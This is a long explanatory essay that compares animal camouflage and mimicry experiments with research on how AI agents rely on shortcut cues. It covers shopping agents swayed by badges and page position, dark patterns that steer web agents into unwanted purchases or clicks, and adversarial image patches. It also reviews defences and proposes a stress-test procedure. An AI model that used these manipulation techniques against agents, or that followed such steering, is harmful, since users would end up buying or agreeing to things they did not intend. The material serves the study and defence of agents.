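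In the household, AgentLM-70B had an interface reliance of 9.9, compared with 0.96 and 1.23 for two models without the training. But in the online shop, where renaming had reduced its score nearly to zero, its interface reliance was only 0.93. An agent may therefore use two names equally when it has both and still fail when the old one disappears. Similarly, image networks followed one cue when texture and shape conflicted but needed another cue most. The measure may also understate some preferences, because adding 1 to both counts pulls the ratio towards 1 when an agent makes few calls.

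Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they learn many tools from few examples, and learn what tools do when there are few tools and plenty of examples. The household and the laboratory have many actions and produced large drops, while database tasks with a single action format produced small ones. The students who hunted virtual prey likewise fell back on a rough cue when the reliable one had eight values to learn, though no source here makes that comparison. But the online shop has only two actions and produced the most severe collapse, so the number of tools can't be the whole explanation.

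Dependence on names can also rise and then fall during training. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B after each of eight passes through a set of training records. On database tasks, its score with the original names rose early on while its scores with new names fell. The scores with new names later recovered. A developer who tracked only the score with the original names might stop training when the agent was most dependent on them.

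### What shopping agents choose

The tags and tool names in these experiments had little or no bearing on the task, but a shopping agent sees cues that may be informative, such as a product's rating, its position on the page or a badge from the shop. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop to measure how much each of these cues matters (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, first released in August 2025). An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added a "sponsored" tag, an "overall pick" tag or a low-stock warning.

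They then fitted a statistical model that gives each product a score, and a higher score means a higher chance of being chosen. The score is a weighted sum of the product's position, tags, rating, and the logarithms of its price and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. A cue with weight *β* multiplies the odds of choosing the product by e^*β*. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "overall pick" tag had a weight of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the tag raises its chance to 24.3%.

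The table shows the same calculation for the other cues. Each entry is the chance that an agent chooses a product with that cue, if the chance would be 10% without it.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from the second row to the first | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
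| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price higher by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three AI models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. They differed most in how they responded to a product's position and the shop's endorsement. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two in the middle. The low-stock warning made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose a product and had no clear effect on the other two.

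Position carried no information in this experiment, because the researchers assigned it at random. But the agents could not detect this, and in a real shop the first row may well contain the better products. Relying on position could therefore be a reasonable policy, like a bird's avoidance of anything striped. An extra test makes this explanation less convincing, because products at the top of the page kept most of their advantage even when the instructions told the agents to ignore position. When the instructions also told them to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "overall pick" tag, but some of the position effect remained. It also remained when the agents received a plain text list instead of a page, so the page layout was not the only cause.

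Besbes and colleagues have since extended the work in the table to newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that endorsements help a product's chances of being chosen, "sponsored" tags hurt them, and the best position depends on the AI model. They also found that updating a model can sharply change which products it buys. A measured cue effect therefore applies to one version of an agent, and an audit may be out of date after the next release.

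More recent work suggests that position matters less when an agent reasons for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared data on human shoppers with 7,000 sessions by five language models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before acting. The agents inspected more products than people did and were less affected by rank. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected what the agents bought mainly at low effort, and more effort reduced the disadvantage of middle products for every model that showed one.

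Like animals that discriminate better when given more time, these agents could evidently compare the products more carefully than they did at low effort. The similarity is only suggestive, because a longer chain of reasoning differs from more time spent looking.

Percentage-point changes are hard to compare across cues because the same influence produces different changes from different starting points. With Claude Sonnet 4, the "overall pick" tag raises a product's 10% chance of being chosen by 14 points, but it would raise a 90% chance by only 6. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) instead measures seller-controlled cues, such as "best-seller" claims and endorsements, in money. An agent chooses between two products, one with the cue, and the researchers raise that product's price until the agent chooses it half the time. The extra price is what the cue is worth to the agent. Under a similar conversion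 of Besbes and colleagues' figures, the "overall pick" tag offsets a price increase of 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Position can distort this measure as well. If an agent always picks the first product and the researchers show each pair in both orders, it will choose the product with the cue exactly half the time at any price. The cue and the price will seem to balance perfectly, even though the agent responded to neither. *A Cue's Hidden Price* warns that other tests based on choices have the same problem, including those in which one language model judges another's work. Looking at the two orders separately reveals the problem, because the agent's choice flips whenever the order does.

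### Why long tasks are harder to test

Paired tests work well when researchers can change one cue and compare one decision. In a longer task, the agent's first action determines what it sees next, so a single change can lead to two quite different tasks. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, when they studied a web agent that tried to use buttons and boxes that did not exist.

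The agent, again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on live websites and received a list of the available actions at every step. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Many were attempts to use something labelled "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which are common on websites but were missing from the current page. The agent seems to have acted on what such sites usually contain, although it had instructions in capital letters to use only the listed actions.

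To find out what triggered these errors, the researchers wanted pairs of nearly identical cases, one where the agent chose a valid action and one where it chose an invalid action. They took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the agent again. It invented an action only 38% of the time. In the other cases it presumably found another valid action, so those pairs lacked the contrast they needed.

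The two runs in each pair also diverged almost at once. At the next step, the agent made the same choice in only 28.1% of pairs, and the pages it had reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where identical pages score 1. Any later difference in behaviour could come from the removed action, the new page or what the agent had done in between. Repeating some runs with nothing removed would show how much of the divergence comes from chance or from live websites changing between visits.

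Even within a single step, an agent may be able to get the information in a hidden cue from another source. Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the agent's internal representation of the action list to see whether its choice depended on the list. The choice changed only if the list was the agent's only source for that action. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover the element's name from the record of its earlier actions. A researcher who scrambled only the list could wrongly conclude that the agent did not need the information in it.

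Looking inside the AI model avoids the need for matched pairs, but it has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict an invalid action from the model's internal activity before the model had written a word. Given one valid and one invalid case, the classifier ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. By pushing the activity in a direction found by a similar classifier, the researchers corrected up to 85% of invalid actions while spoiling 7% of valid ones. When they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the original data format, the same push corrected only 58%. The classifier had partly learned a feature of the format, so the tool for studying the agent also relied on a shortcut.

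In a paired test, researchers can isolate a cue's immediate effect by saving the agent's full history up to one decision, changing the cue everywhere it appears, and comparing only the next action. This misses effects that build up over several steps. To measure those, they can assign the cue at random across many complete runs and compare the average results. That would show whether the cue makes the agent fail more often, but finding the step at which it goes wrong would take further tests.

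## How cues are exploited by evolution, by design and by chance

The cues an observer relies on may become unreliable once others can benefit from its habits. For example, a shopping agent that favours products with an "overall pick" tag gives the shop a reason to put the tag on whatever it most wants to sell. Moths that birds overlook leave more offspring, so natural selection improves their camouflage without anyone planning it. Some web designers deliberately hide costs or exaggerate demand. A cue can also stop working by chance, when the environment changes for reasons unrelated to the observer.

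### Moths that evolve while jays hunt them

Most experiments on camouflage compare a few fixed patterns. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, let the patterns evolve. Four blue jays hunted digital moths, small grey triangles on a speckled background, and the moths the jays missed were the most likely to breed.

Each moth had a virtual chromosome of 117 bytes, which specified 18 overlapping patches on its wings as well as its overall brightness and contrast. Each generation had 200 moths, and each moth appeared once a day to one of the jays. Half the pictures contained no moth. An overlooked moth was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth that the jays found. Among the moths they found, the one they took longest to find had a 25% better chance of becoming a parent than the one they found fastest. The computer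 then combined the chromosomes of pairs of parents and flipped each bit with a probability of 0.003, or about three bits per offspring. The next day, the jays hunted the new generation.

Bond and Kamil ran the experiment three times, each for 100 generations from the same starting population. They measured *crypticity* by how closely a moth's mixture of greys matched the background's, and diversity by how much the moths in a generation differed from the most typical one. By the last five generations, average crypticity had risen from 0.47 to 0.60 and diversity from 0.27 to 0.53.

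Some of this could have happened without any jays, because mutation alone adds variety. Bond and Kamil therefore simulated 200 lines of moths in which every moth was equally likely to breed. In another 200 lines, a formula based on the jays' average performance set each moth's chance of breeding. The formula accounted for how well hidden a moth was, but not for how common its pattern was. It also included the jays' tendency to find well-hidden moths more easily when most of the other moths were well hidden too, so a change in how carefully the jays searched could not explain any remaining difference.

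In all three lines, the moths hunted by jays were better hidden than the unselected moths, but not as well hidden as those selected by the formula. The hunted moths were more diverse than the formula's moths in all three lines, and more diverse than the unselected moths in two. In those two lines, diversity jumped when mutations affecting overall brightness or contrast spread through the population. The jays evidently favoured variety, but how much evolved depended partly on which mutations happened to occur.

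The order in which the jays found the moths suggests how their hunting favoured variety. Bond and Kamil compared each moth with the last one the same jay had found. Among the best-hidden moths, those that looked least like the previous find were the most likely to escape, but resemblance made no clear difference among moths that were easier to find. Search images should produce this effect, which earlier experiments had shown only with a few fixed types of prey, not with patterns that varied continuously.

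### Why a focused predator breeds variety

Suppose that 90% of the moths have one pattern and 10% have another, and that both match the background equally well. The jays have mostly been finding the common pattern, so they detect 85% of the common moths but only 65% of the rare ones. If an overlooked moth is 2.5 times as likely to breed as one that the jays find, the relative breeding success of the two types is

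common: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 2.5 = 1.225

rare: 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 2.5 = 1.525

A rare moth therefore leaves about 24% more offspring than a common one, and the rare type's share rises from 10% to about 12% in one generation. As it becomes more common, the jays find it more often and focus on it more, so its advantage shrinks. A third pattern can then spread in the same way. If a predator found both types equally well whatever their numbers, being rare would give no advantage.

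This also explains why the moths hunted by jays were less well hidden than those selected by the formula. A moderately hidden moth could survive the jays if it looked unusual, but the formula did not take unusualness into account. The jays' accuracy also rose and fell in a cycle of about ten generations, as it might if they repeatedly learned to find one pattern and then had to find the next. Bond and Kamil could not check this directly because their moths did not fall into distinct types they could count.

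A predator's focus on common prey preserves variety only if the predator can learn to find each type once it becomes common. In one of Bond and Kamil's earlier experiments, a new type was so distinctive and so well hidden that the jays found very few of its members even as their numbers grew, and it drove every other type to extinction.

### Breeding camouflage with a computer

Four jays can test only a few hundred moths a day. Fennell, Talas and colleagues (2021), in *The Camouflage Machine*, sped up testing by using people as predators and then replacing them with neural networks. People searched photographs of English woodland or Spanish semi-desert for a patterned sphere and pressed a key to show which side of the screen it was on. Nine numbers described each pattern, three for each of its two colours and three for its texture, which allowed about 6 × 10¹⁷ different patterns.

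A genetic algorithm bred new patterns every 50 trials, either from those that took longest to find or, for other participants, from those found fastest. The 40 people in the main experiment each completed 1,000 trials. Fennell and colleagues then trained networks to predict how long a person would take to find a given pattern, and used their predictions to continue the breeding without people.

To check the results, the researchers asked 25 new people to find the 25 woodland patterns that the networks rated hardest. These took longer to find than a pattern that the British armed forces had used for more than 40 years (*p* = 0.026) or a sphere in the average colour of the woodland (*p* = 0.047). This evidence is fairly modest, and the military pattern was not meant for small spheres. There was much clearer evidence that the patterns bred to be conspicuous were easier to find than either comparison.

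The best-hidden patterns in each setting looked quite different, although the networks predicted similar search times for all of them. These networks had no search images, so the variety in these patterns must have a different cause from the variety produced by the jays. Many patterns hid the sphere about equally well. Variety among moths is therefore weak evidence that predators form search images, unless researchers compare it, as Bond and Kamil did, with the variety in a population that evolved under selection that did not depend on how common each pattern was.

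### Images designed to mislead networks

People who make images to mislead a network can also search for effective patterns, often with direct access to the network. Many early images of this kind contained small changes to many pixels, which looked like noise to people and revealed little about why the network failed. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, the work inspired by eyespots, looked for changes that a person could describe. It also mentions the mimic octopus, which copies the banded pattern of a sea snake but not its shape. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of one as a sea snake.

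The researchers used an image generator to make small patches that caused ResNet50 to favour a chosen label in many different photographs. Small pictures of the object itself had almost no effect, with an average confidence in the label of 0.24%. An effective patch could look like something else entirely. It exploited cues that the network had learned, which were not necessarily the ones people would use to recognise the object.

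Some of the patches also worked when printed. The researchers printed the ten most effective of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine different objects. The network's confidence in the intended label averaged 31% but varied widely, and the average would probably have been lower for randomly chosen patches.

If people can describe a patch, it suggests which cue the network is using. The researchers tested such suggestions by pasting ordinary objects into photographs. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, but it classified the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. Because the traffic light came from an ordinary photograph, the mistake could not be due to an invisible detail of the patch.

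The examples do not show how often such combinations fool a network. The researchers tried up to ten objects for most of the mistakes they studied, and displayed the six most affected photographs out of 50. A person also had to notice the circles and think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated this search in a 2022 follow-up.

### Websites designed to mislead people

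*Dark patterns* are designs that steer people towards choices they did not intend to make, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. They were designed for human users, but two studies first released in late 2025 found that they often work on AI agents too.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal where they could switch 14 dark patterns on or off. They tested six web agents, all using GPT-4o, on 88 combinations of a task and one dark pattern, three times each. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) counts 50 shopping combinations among the 88, so the averages mostly reflect results from the shop.

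The agents fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 12% to 72%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, excludes tasks an agent failed.

| Agent | Fell for the dark pattern | Completed the task | Fell for it when they completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 56% | 72% |
| BrowserUse | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 46% | 64% |
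| VisualWebArena | 31% | 19% | 31% |
| WebArena | 15% | 23% | 22% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 30% | 28% |

Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts in which the less successful agents failed the task but avoided the dark pattern. Most of those agents got stuck or gave up before the pattern could affect them, which explains some of their apparent resistance. The last column suggests this isn't the only reason, because these agents also fell for fewer patterns in the tasks they completed. Those may have been the easier tasks, so the difference could still overstate their caution.

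Dark patterns together could have effects that none had alone. BrowserUse ignored an advertisement for political donations when it was the only dark pattern on the news site, but clicked the donate button when three pop-ups were also active. The agent worked from the page's code, without screenshots, and could press buttons that a pop-up would have covered for a person.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) compared how dark patterns affect web agents and people. They created 600 web tasks with dark patterns and saved copies of another 100 from live websites. On versions of the created tasks without dark patterns, every agent succeeded at least 98.7% of the time and none ended up with the unwanted outcome. The table shows how often the patterns worked on two of the agents and on people.

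| Kind of dark pattern | GPT-5 | o3 with Browser-Use | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (extra items or charges) | 63% | 50% | 55% |
| Urgency (countdowns, "almost gone") | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| Misdirection (confusing wording or layout) | 51% | 56% | 23% |
| Social proof (claims that others are buying) | 89% | 60% | 18% |
| Obstruction (extra steps in the way) | 96% | 86% | 44% |
| Forced action (an apparently compulsory step) | 65% | 67% | 34% |
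| All created tasks | 71% | 60% | 31% |

People were most vulnerable to sneaking, which worked about as well on the agents. People and agents differed much more in their vulnerability to social proof. A dark pattern's effect on people is therefore a poor guide to its effect on an agent, even though its designers had people in mind.

The created tasks may exaggerate the difference, because Cuvin and colleagues tested a first version of each task on an agent and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. They did not do this with people. But the difference also appeared in the tasks from live websites, where dark patterns worked on people 33% of the time and on agents 55% to 71% of the time.

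### Whether more capable agents resist better

Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible to dark patterns. The smallest of four Qwen2.5-VL models fell for 38.5% of them and the largest for 73.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more susceptible when it was allowed to reason for longer. In one task, it closed a pop-up that urged it to buy a certain air fryer before it was "gone forever". When it had little room to reason, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another product, but when it had much more, it later treated the advertisement as a possible sign of quality and bought the air fryer.

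The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of the tasks, while the largest completed 38.6%. In about half of its attempts, the smallest model neither succeeded nor fell for the pattern. As with the weaker agents in the other study, some of its resistance probably came from not getting far enough to be misled.

A newer study, *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), counted only good outcomes and found the opposite trend. It used nine mock marketplaces in which exactly one product best met each request. In one version, the marketplace promoted other products through eight kinds of steering, including sponsored places and late disclosure of costs. All the relevant facts were accurate and available before purchase. Across five families of AI models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it.

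In the mock general store, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product under steering when they used little reasoning. The newer GPT-5.6-Sol bought it in 51.7% of attempts, and in 90% when it reasoned for longer. More reasoning was not enough in a store with 2,112 products, where GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product 90% of the time without steering but never in 50 attempts with it. In every failure, it stopped on the first of 88 pages.

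An agent that buys nothing has avoided a dark pattern but has not bought the best product, so weak agents look better in *DECEPTICON* than in *CAVEAT*. The two trends may also differ because most of the improvement in *CAVEAT* appeared in models released after those in the earlier study. Greater ability seems to help an agent resist steering when it also leads the agent to compare more options, but not when it only makes the agent better at reaching the checkout.

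Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored place near the top of the results. The agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts before the move and in all 60 afterwards, but purchases rose from 0 to 48. The prominent position must have changed how the agents judged the product as well as how often they saw it.

### When a cue fails by accident

Mayflies live in water as larvae, and the adults return to water to lay their eggs. They find it by the horizontally polarised light that its surface reflects. For most of their history this cue was reliable, because few other surfaces reflected such light so strongly. Dry asphalt can also reflect it, sometimes more strongly polarised than the light from water, so mayflies swarm over roads and lay their eggs there, where the eggs die. Biologists call this an *ecological trap*, in which a change in the environment makes an animal prefer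 a place where it does badly. The people who built the roads had no reason to deceive the mayflies.

A change to a web page can cause a similar accident by removing a cue instead of copying one. Ersoy and colleagues altered a pop-up that offered a premium membership. Some changes mainly affected its code, some mainly its appearance, and some both. One change replaced the words on the buttons with pictures of the same words. A person could still read the buttons, but an agent that relied on the page's code might not be able to.

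The code changes reduced BrowserUse's task completion rate by 83% and Skyvern's by 58%, relative to the original version. DoBrowser stopped completing the task. The other three agents had never completed it with the original pop-up, so they could not do worse. The experiment used only one pop-up and 24 attempts per agent. It does not show how often real redesigns cause such failures, but a designer could easily make such changes for harmless reasons.

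In several cases, the altered pop-up also became less effective as a dark pattern, because the agents no longer understood it well enough to accept its offer. An accidental change can hurt a deceiver as well as an observer. Similarly, Rubin and Kawahara write that a mimic that closely resembles another species may lose its protection if that species' appearance or range changes.

The wording of a request can also change what an agent does without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol for a product that was best on two qualities, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, without saying which mattered more. In 45 of 50 attempts, it bought whichever of the products it had inspected was best on the first quality. When the researchers reversed the order, it favoured the quality now listed first in 41 of 50. People often mention the more important quality first,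 so word order can be a useful cue, but it misleads the agent when the user is only listing two requirements, not ranking them.

### What an exploiter needs to know

Evolution needs no knowledge of the observer, while an engineer may know every weight in a network. They differ just as much in what feedback guides their changes and how quickly it arrives.

| Source of the misleading cue | Knowledge of the observer | Feedback | Speed of adaptation |
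|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving prey | None | Which individuals survive and breed | One generation at a time |
| Designer of images for a network | Often the network's weights | The effect of each small change on its answer | As fast as a computer can test changes |
| Designer of a deceptive website | How people behave | Sales, sign-ups and clicks | As fast as the site can change |
| Accident | None | None | No adaptation |

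A designer with limited access to an observer can test patterns on a substitute instead. Fennell and colleagues needed 40,000 human trials to train their networks, but could then evaluate another 100,000 patterns without showing them to anyone. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* reports that patches designed to mislead a group of networks could also mislead a network outside the group. Keeping a network's weights secret therefore gives only partial protection.

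How much an exploiter needs to know may also depend on the kind of deception. Rubin and Kawahara distinguish prey that closely match another object from prey that create an illusion by exploiting shortcuts in the observer's senses. They suggest that a close match should work on a wide range of observers, while an illusion has to be more closely tailored to a particular observer's senses. The patches are more like illusions, because they worked much better on the network than small pictures of the object itself did. Their ability to transfer to another network is therefore more surprising, and it suggests that the networks had learned some of the same cues.

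A cue that misleads by accident does not adapt when the observer improves. If a developer teaches an agent to read buttons whose labels are images of text, those buttons will not change to defeat it, but a designer who profits from confusing the agent may try something else. The same failure can therefore need a single repair or a continuing defence, depending on whether anyone benefits from it.

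### Retraining and other replies

As the moths in Bond and Kamil's experiment became harder to see, the jays' accuracy remained almost constant within each line and improved from one line to the next. The four jays did this by learning, since only the moths evolved. The experiment therefore shows only part of *coevolution*, in which predators and prey both evolve in response to each other over many generations.

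Developers try something similar through *adversarial training*. They create inputs that mislead a network, train it to respond to them correctly, and may then look for new inputs that mislead the retrained network. The researchers behind the bee and the traffic light found that this helped against their patches, but they note that training against one kind of attack may not protect against others. A network that has learned to ignore faint noise may still be misled by an unexpected combination of ordinary objects.

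Adversarial training resembles coevolution only loosely. The developer controls both sides, so the network trains only on the kinds of attack the developer thought to include. An exploiter can also keep experimenting after training ends. If developers concentrate on the most common attacks, uncommon ones may gain an advantage, as the jays' focus on common moths helped unusual moths survive.

*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate checker trained to approve or reject each click before an agent makes it. Approving a deceptive click carried ten times the penalty of rejecting a good one. In the simplest case, with the same confidence in every answer and no other adjustments, the checker should approve a click only if it is at least 85% likely to be good, compared with 50% if the penalties were equal. The same calculation explains why a bird avoids insects that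 might sting. When Zhang and colleagues removed the unequal penalties, the checker's approval rate for deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

The checker's quality mattered as well as its caution. Without a checker, the agent UI-TARS fell for deception in 23.5% of 200 tasks and completed 43.5% of them. A checker based on the same model reduced deception to 1.5% and raised completion to 58%. A checker based on a smaller model eliminated deception but lowered completion to 35.5%, much as a bird that refuses every striped insect is safer but misses the edible ones.

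For a weaker agent, either half of the checker's preparation alone slightly increased deception, from 2% to 5.5% or 4.5%, but the two halves together eliminated it. These are only 4, 11 and 9 tasks out of 200, so chance could explain much of the increase. Zhang and colleagues also used static screenshots and took their training and test examples from the same collection. Their results show that a checker can learn to recognise familiar kinds of deception, but they don't show how it would handle a new kind or a page that changes as the agent uses it.

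Warnings are easier to add than a trained checker, but they help less consistently. In Cuvin and colleagues' experiments, agents completed 23.4% of tasks on average without a defence, 42.6% with descriptions of dark patterns in their instructions, and 58.3% when a second model pointed out suspicious parts of each page. Against misdirection, however, agents did worse with the second model than with the written descriptions. In two of Ersoy and colleagues' tasks, agents still fell for dark patterns 43% of the time after being told specifically how to avoid them.

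An observer can also change its behaviour to depend less on the misleading cue. A predator often struggles to follow one fish in a school of similar fish. Rubin and Kawahara describe seabirds that work together to break up the school, and a bird of prey that dives into a swarm of bats and grabs the nearest one. Neither method seems to make the predator better at tracking one animal within the group.

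Li and colleagues likewise improved their shopping agents by changing how they shopped. The agent had to write down the user's requirements before it began, and it could call a tool to check whether it had searched widely enough and resolved any missing facts before it bought anything. In the large store, this raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of buying the best product from 0% to 80%, although the agent took longer. Telling the agent to behave the same way, without the written record or the tool, raised the rate only to 13.3%. The tool alone raised it to 66.7%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from searching further and checking the evidence.

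A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, bought the best product only 4.2% of the time with the same procedure, and 22.9% after further training to follow it. The marketplace kept using the same kinds of steering after the agents improved in all these tests. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the agents on a platform that changes its methods in response.

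## Stress tests modelled on camouflage and mimicry experiments

A developer who repairs only known failures leaves an agent's other shortcuts for someone else to find. Biologists who study camouflage and mimicry have long looked for such shortcuts in animals, which can't describe them, and their experiments suggest a seven-step test for learned agents. Researchers have tried some of the steps on AI systems, but the other steps and the procedure as a whole are proposals.

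| Step | What it detects | What would count as failure | Use on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List candidate cues | Properties that may sway the agent | The listed cues predict its ordinary choices poorly | Tried |
| 2. Vary the cues independently | Separate and joint effects | Cues that say nothing about quality change its choices | Tried, mainly for separate effects |
| 3. Grade the resemblance | How close a copy must be to work | A rough or exaggerated copy outweighs a real difference in quality | Tried in part, with price and ratings |
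| 4. Compare runs with sudden switches | A temporary focus on recent cases | It misses more cases of a new type after a run than after a mixture | Proposal |
| 5. Vary how often the cue is truthful | Whether reliance follows reliability | It keeps following a cue that has often been wrong | Tried in training, a proposal for agents in use |
| 6. Let test cases evolve | Unlisted cues and combinations | Evolved cases mislead it more than control cases do | Tried in part, a proposal with full controls |
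| 7. Repeat on several AI models | How widely a result applies | A finding or repair holds for only one of them | Tried |

### Listing candidate cues

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that books hotels. The testers first list the properties that might affect its choice. Some should matter, such as price, location and guest ratings. Others are cues that a hotel or a website can change without improving anyone's stay, such as a badge, a place at the top of the page or the wording of the description. The testers need both kinds because the effect of a badge is easier to judge when compared with the effect of a lower price.

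The list of cues will have gaps. The program that imitated pigeons could not select an insect's size, because nobody had given it that measurement. Testers can look for gaps before they edit anything. They show the agent the same ordinary pages twice and count how often it repeats its choice, then check how well the listed cues predict its choices on pages they had set aside. If the agent repeats its choice 90% of the time but the predictions are right only 60% of the time, either the agent is responding to something not on the list or the predictions combine the listed cues incorrectly.

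The shopping experiment by Besbes and colleagues shows that a list of tested features can miss much of what influences an agent's choices. Their equation gives each product a constant, which captures the combined effect of the brand, the picture and everything else they did not vary. A large constant means that something in this group makes the agent more likely to choose the product, but it doesn't identify what. Such preferences can be strong and can differ between AI models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time.

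### A badge at the top of the page

In the invented example, each search shows the agent five hotels of equal quality and price. The testers pick one as the target and vary whether it has a badge and whether it is at the top of the page. They run 200 searches for each of the four combinations and count how often the agent books the target.

| | Lower on the page | Top of the page |
|---|---|---|
| No badge | 20% | 30% |
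| Badge | 35% | 75% |

The badge alone adds 15 percentage points, and the top position alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, the agent would book a target with both cues 45% of the time. It books it 75% of the time, and the difference is the *interaction* between the cues:

interaction = 75 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 30 points

To see how much of this could be chance, the testers work out *p*(1 − *p*)/200 for each of the four rates, add the results and take the square root. This gives a standard error of 6.3 points and a 95% interval of about 18 to 42 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

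Testers who changed one cue at a time would never test the badge and the top position together. They would expect a hotel that bought both to gain 25 points, when it would gain 55.

An interaction in percentage points can also arise from the choice of scale. Besbes and colleagues' equation multiplies the odds of a choice instead of adding to its percentage. The badge multiplies the odds by 2.15 and the top position by 1.71, which together predict a rate of 48%. An observed rate of 48% would have meant a small interaction in percentage points and none in the odds. The observed 75% is far above both predictions, so the conclusion does not depend on the scale.

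Besbes and colleagues varied tags and position independently, but their main equation includes only the separate effect of each, so it can't show whether an "overall pick" tag counts for more in the top row. Adding an interaction term between tag and position would test this with the same data.

### More cues than anyone can combine

Ten cues that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and 200 trials of each would take 204,800 searches. Testers can learn most of what they need from a standard *fractional design*, which uses 128 of the combinations, chosen so that testers can separate the ten individual effects and all 45 interactions between pairs. Because every search contributes to every estimate, seven trials of each combination, or 896 searches, would measure each interaction about as precisely as the 800 searches in the example measured a single interaction.

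Limiting the analysis to pairs of cues assumes that groups of three or more have no additional effect of their own. With 45 pairs and the usual 5% threshold, testers should also expect about two false alarms even if no interactions exist, so they should repeat any striking result with new searches.

Weaker interactions take more searches to detect. If the true interaction between badge and position were 10 points instead of 30, the testers would need about 660 searches for each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

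Besbes and colleagues instead assigned all the cues at random at the same time. They generated 500 scenarios for each of eight kinds of product and obtained nearly 4,000 usable choices from each AI model. Random assignment is easier to set up than a fractional design and handles prices and ratings, which have many possible values. A fractional design balances the combinations exactly, which matters more when each trial is expensive.

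### Rough copies and exaggerated ones

Taylor and colleagues printed a series of insects that changed from fly to wasp in measured steps, including some with wasp features more exaggerated than any real wasp's. Testers could vary the badge in the same way, starting with no badge, then trying a plain label, an unofficial badge in similar colours, the official badge, and finally a version with a larger design and stronger wording.

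If only the official badge works, a dishonest hotel has to forge it, and the website can look for forgeries. If a plain label works almost as well, any hotel can exploit the agent by adding a few words to its listing. It would be even more worrying if an exaggerated badge worked better than the official one, because hotels with false badges could outcompete those with real ones.

The five hotels in the example are equally good, so the agent's preference for the target has not yet harmed the traveller. Testers can measure the possible harm by converting the badge's effect into money, as in *A Cue's Hidden Price*.

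Besbes and colleagues similarly varied the strength of a core feature. They showed agents products that were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1%, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper product in more than 25% of trials and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than 63%. A 10% discount led to far fewer errors. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, the error rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71.7% for GPT-4o. Misleading cues can more easily decide an agent's choice when it overlooks small real advantages.

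Steps that look equal to a designer may not be equal for the agent, so testers with access to an AI model's internal activity could space the steps by how much that activity changes. *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* describes measurements of this kind for camouflage. The researchers trained AlexNet, an early image network, on 3,019 pictures of clear and camouflaged animals in 15 groups. They treated the network's 15 outputs for each picture as a position in space, then measured how its response to each group changed with distance from the group's centre.

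The response sometimes grew stronger with distance when the centre was the average position. It weakened steadily, as it does in animals, only when the researchers searched for a centre that produced this pattern, so the match with animals is weaker evidence than it appears. The pictures also showed different animals in different places, so it's impossible to tell from the distances which cue made an animal hard to recognise. Using pictures that differ in one graded cue would make the method more informative.

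### Eight hidden fees in a row

The blue jay experiments compared runs of one kind of moth with mixed runs. To adapt this design, testers could have the hotel agent flag listings that conceal a compulsory charge. Eight listings in one sequence hide a cleaning fee, while eight in the other hide a mixture of charges. Listings with no hidden charge appear equally often in both sequences, and both end with the same listing, which hides a parking charge. Each sequence needs a fresh context so that nothing carries over from the previous one.

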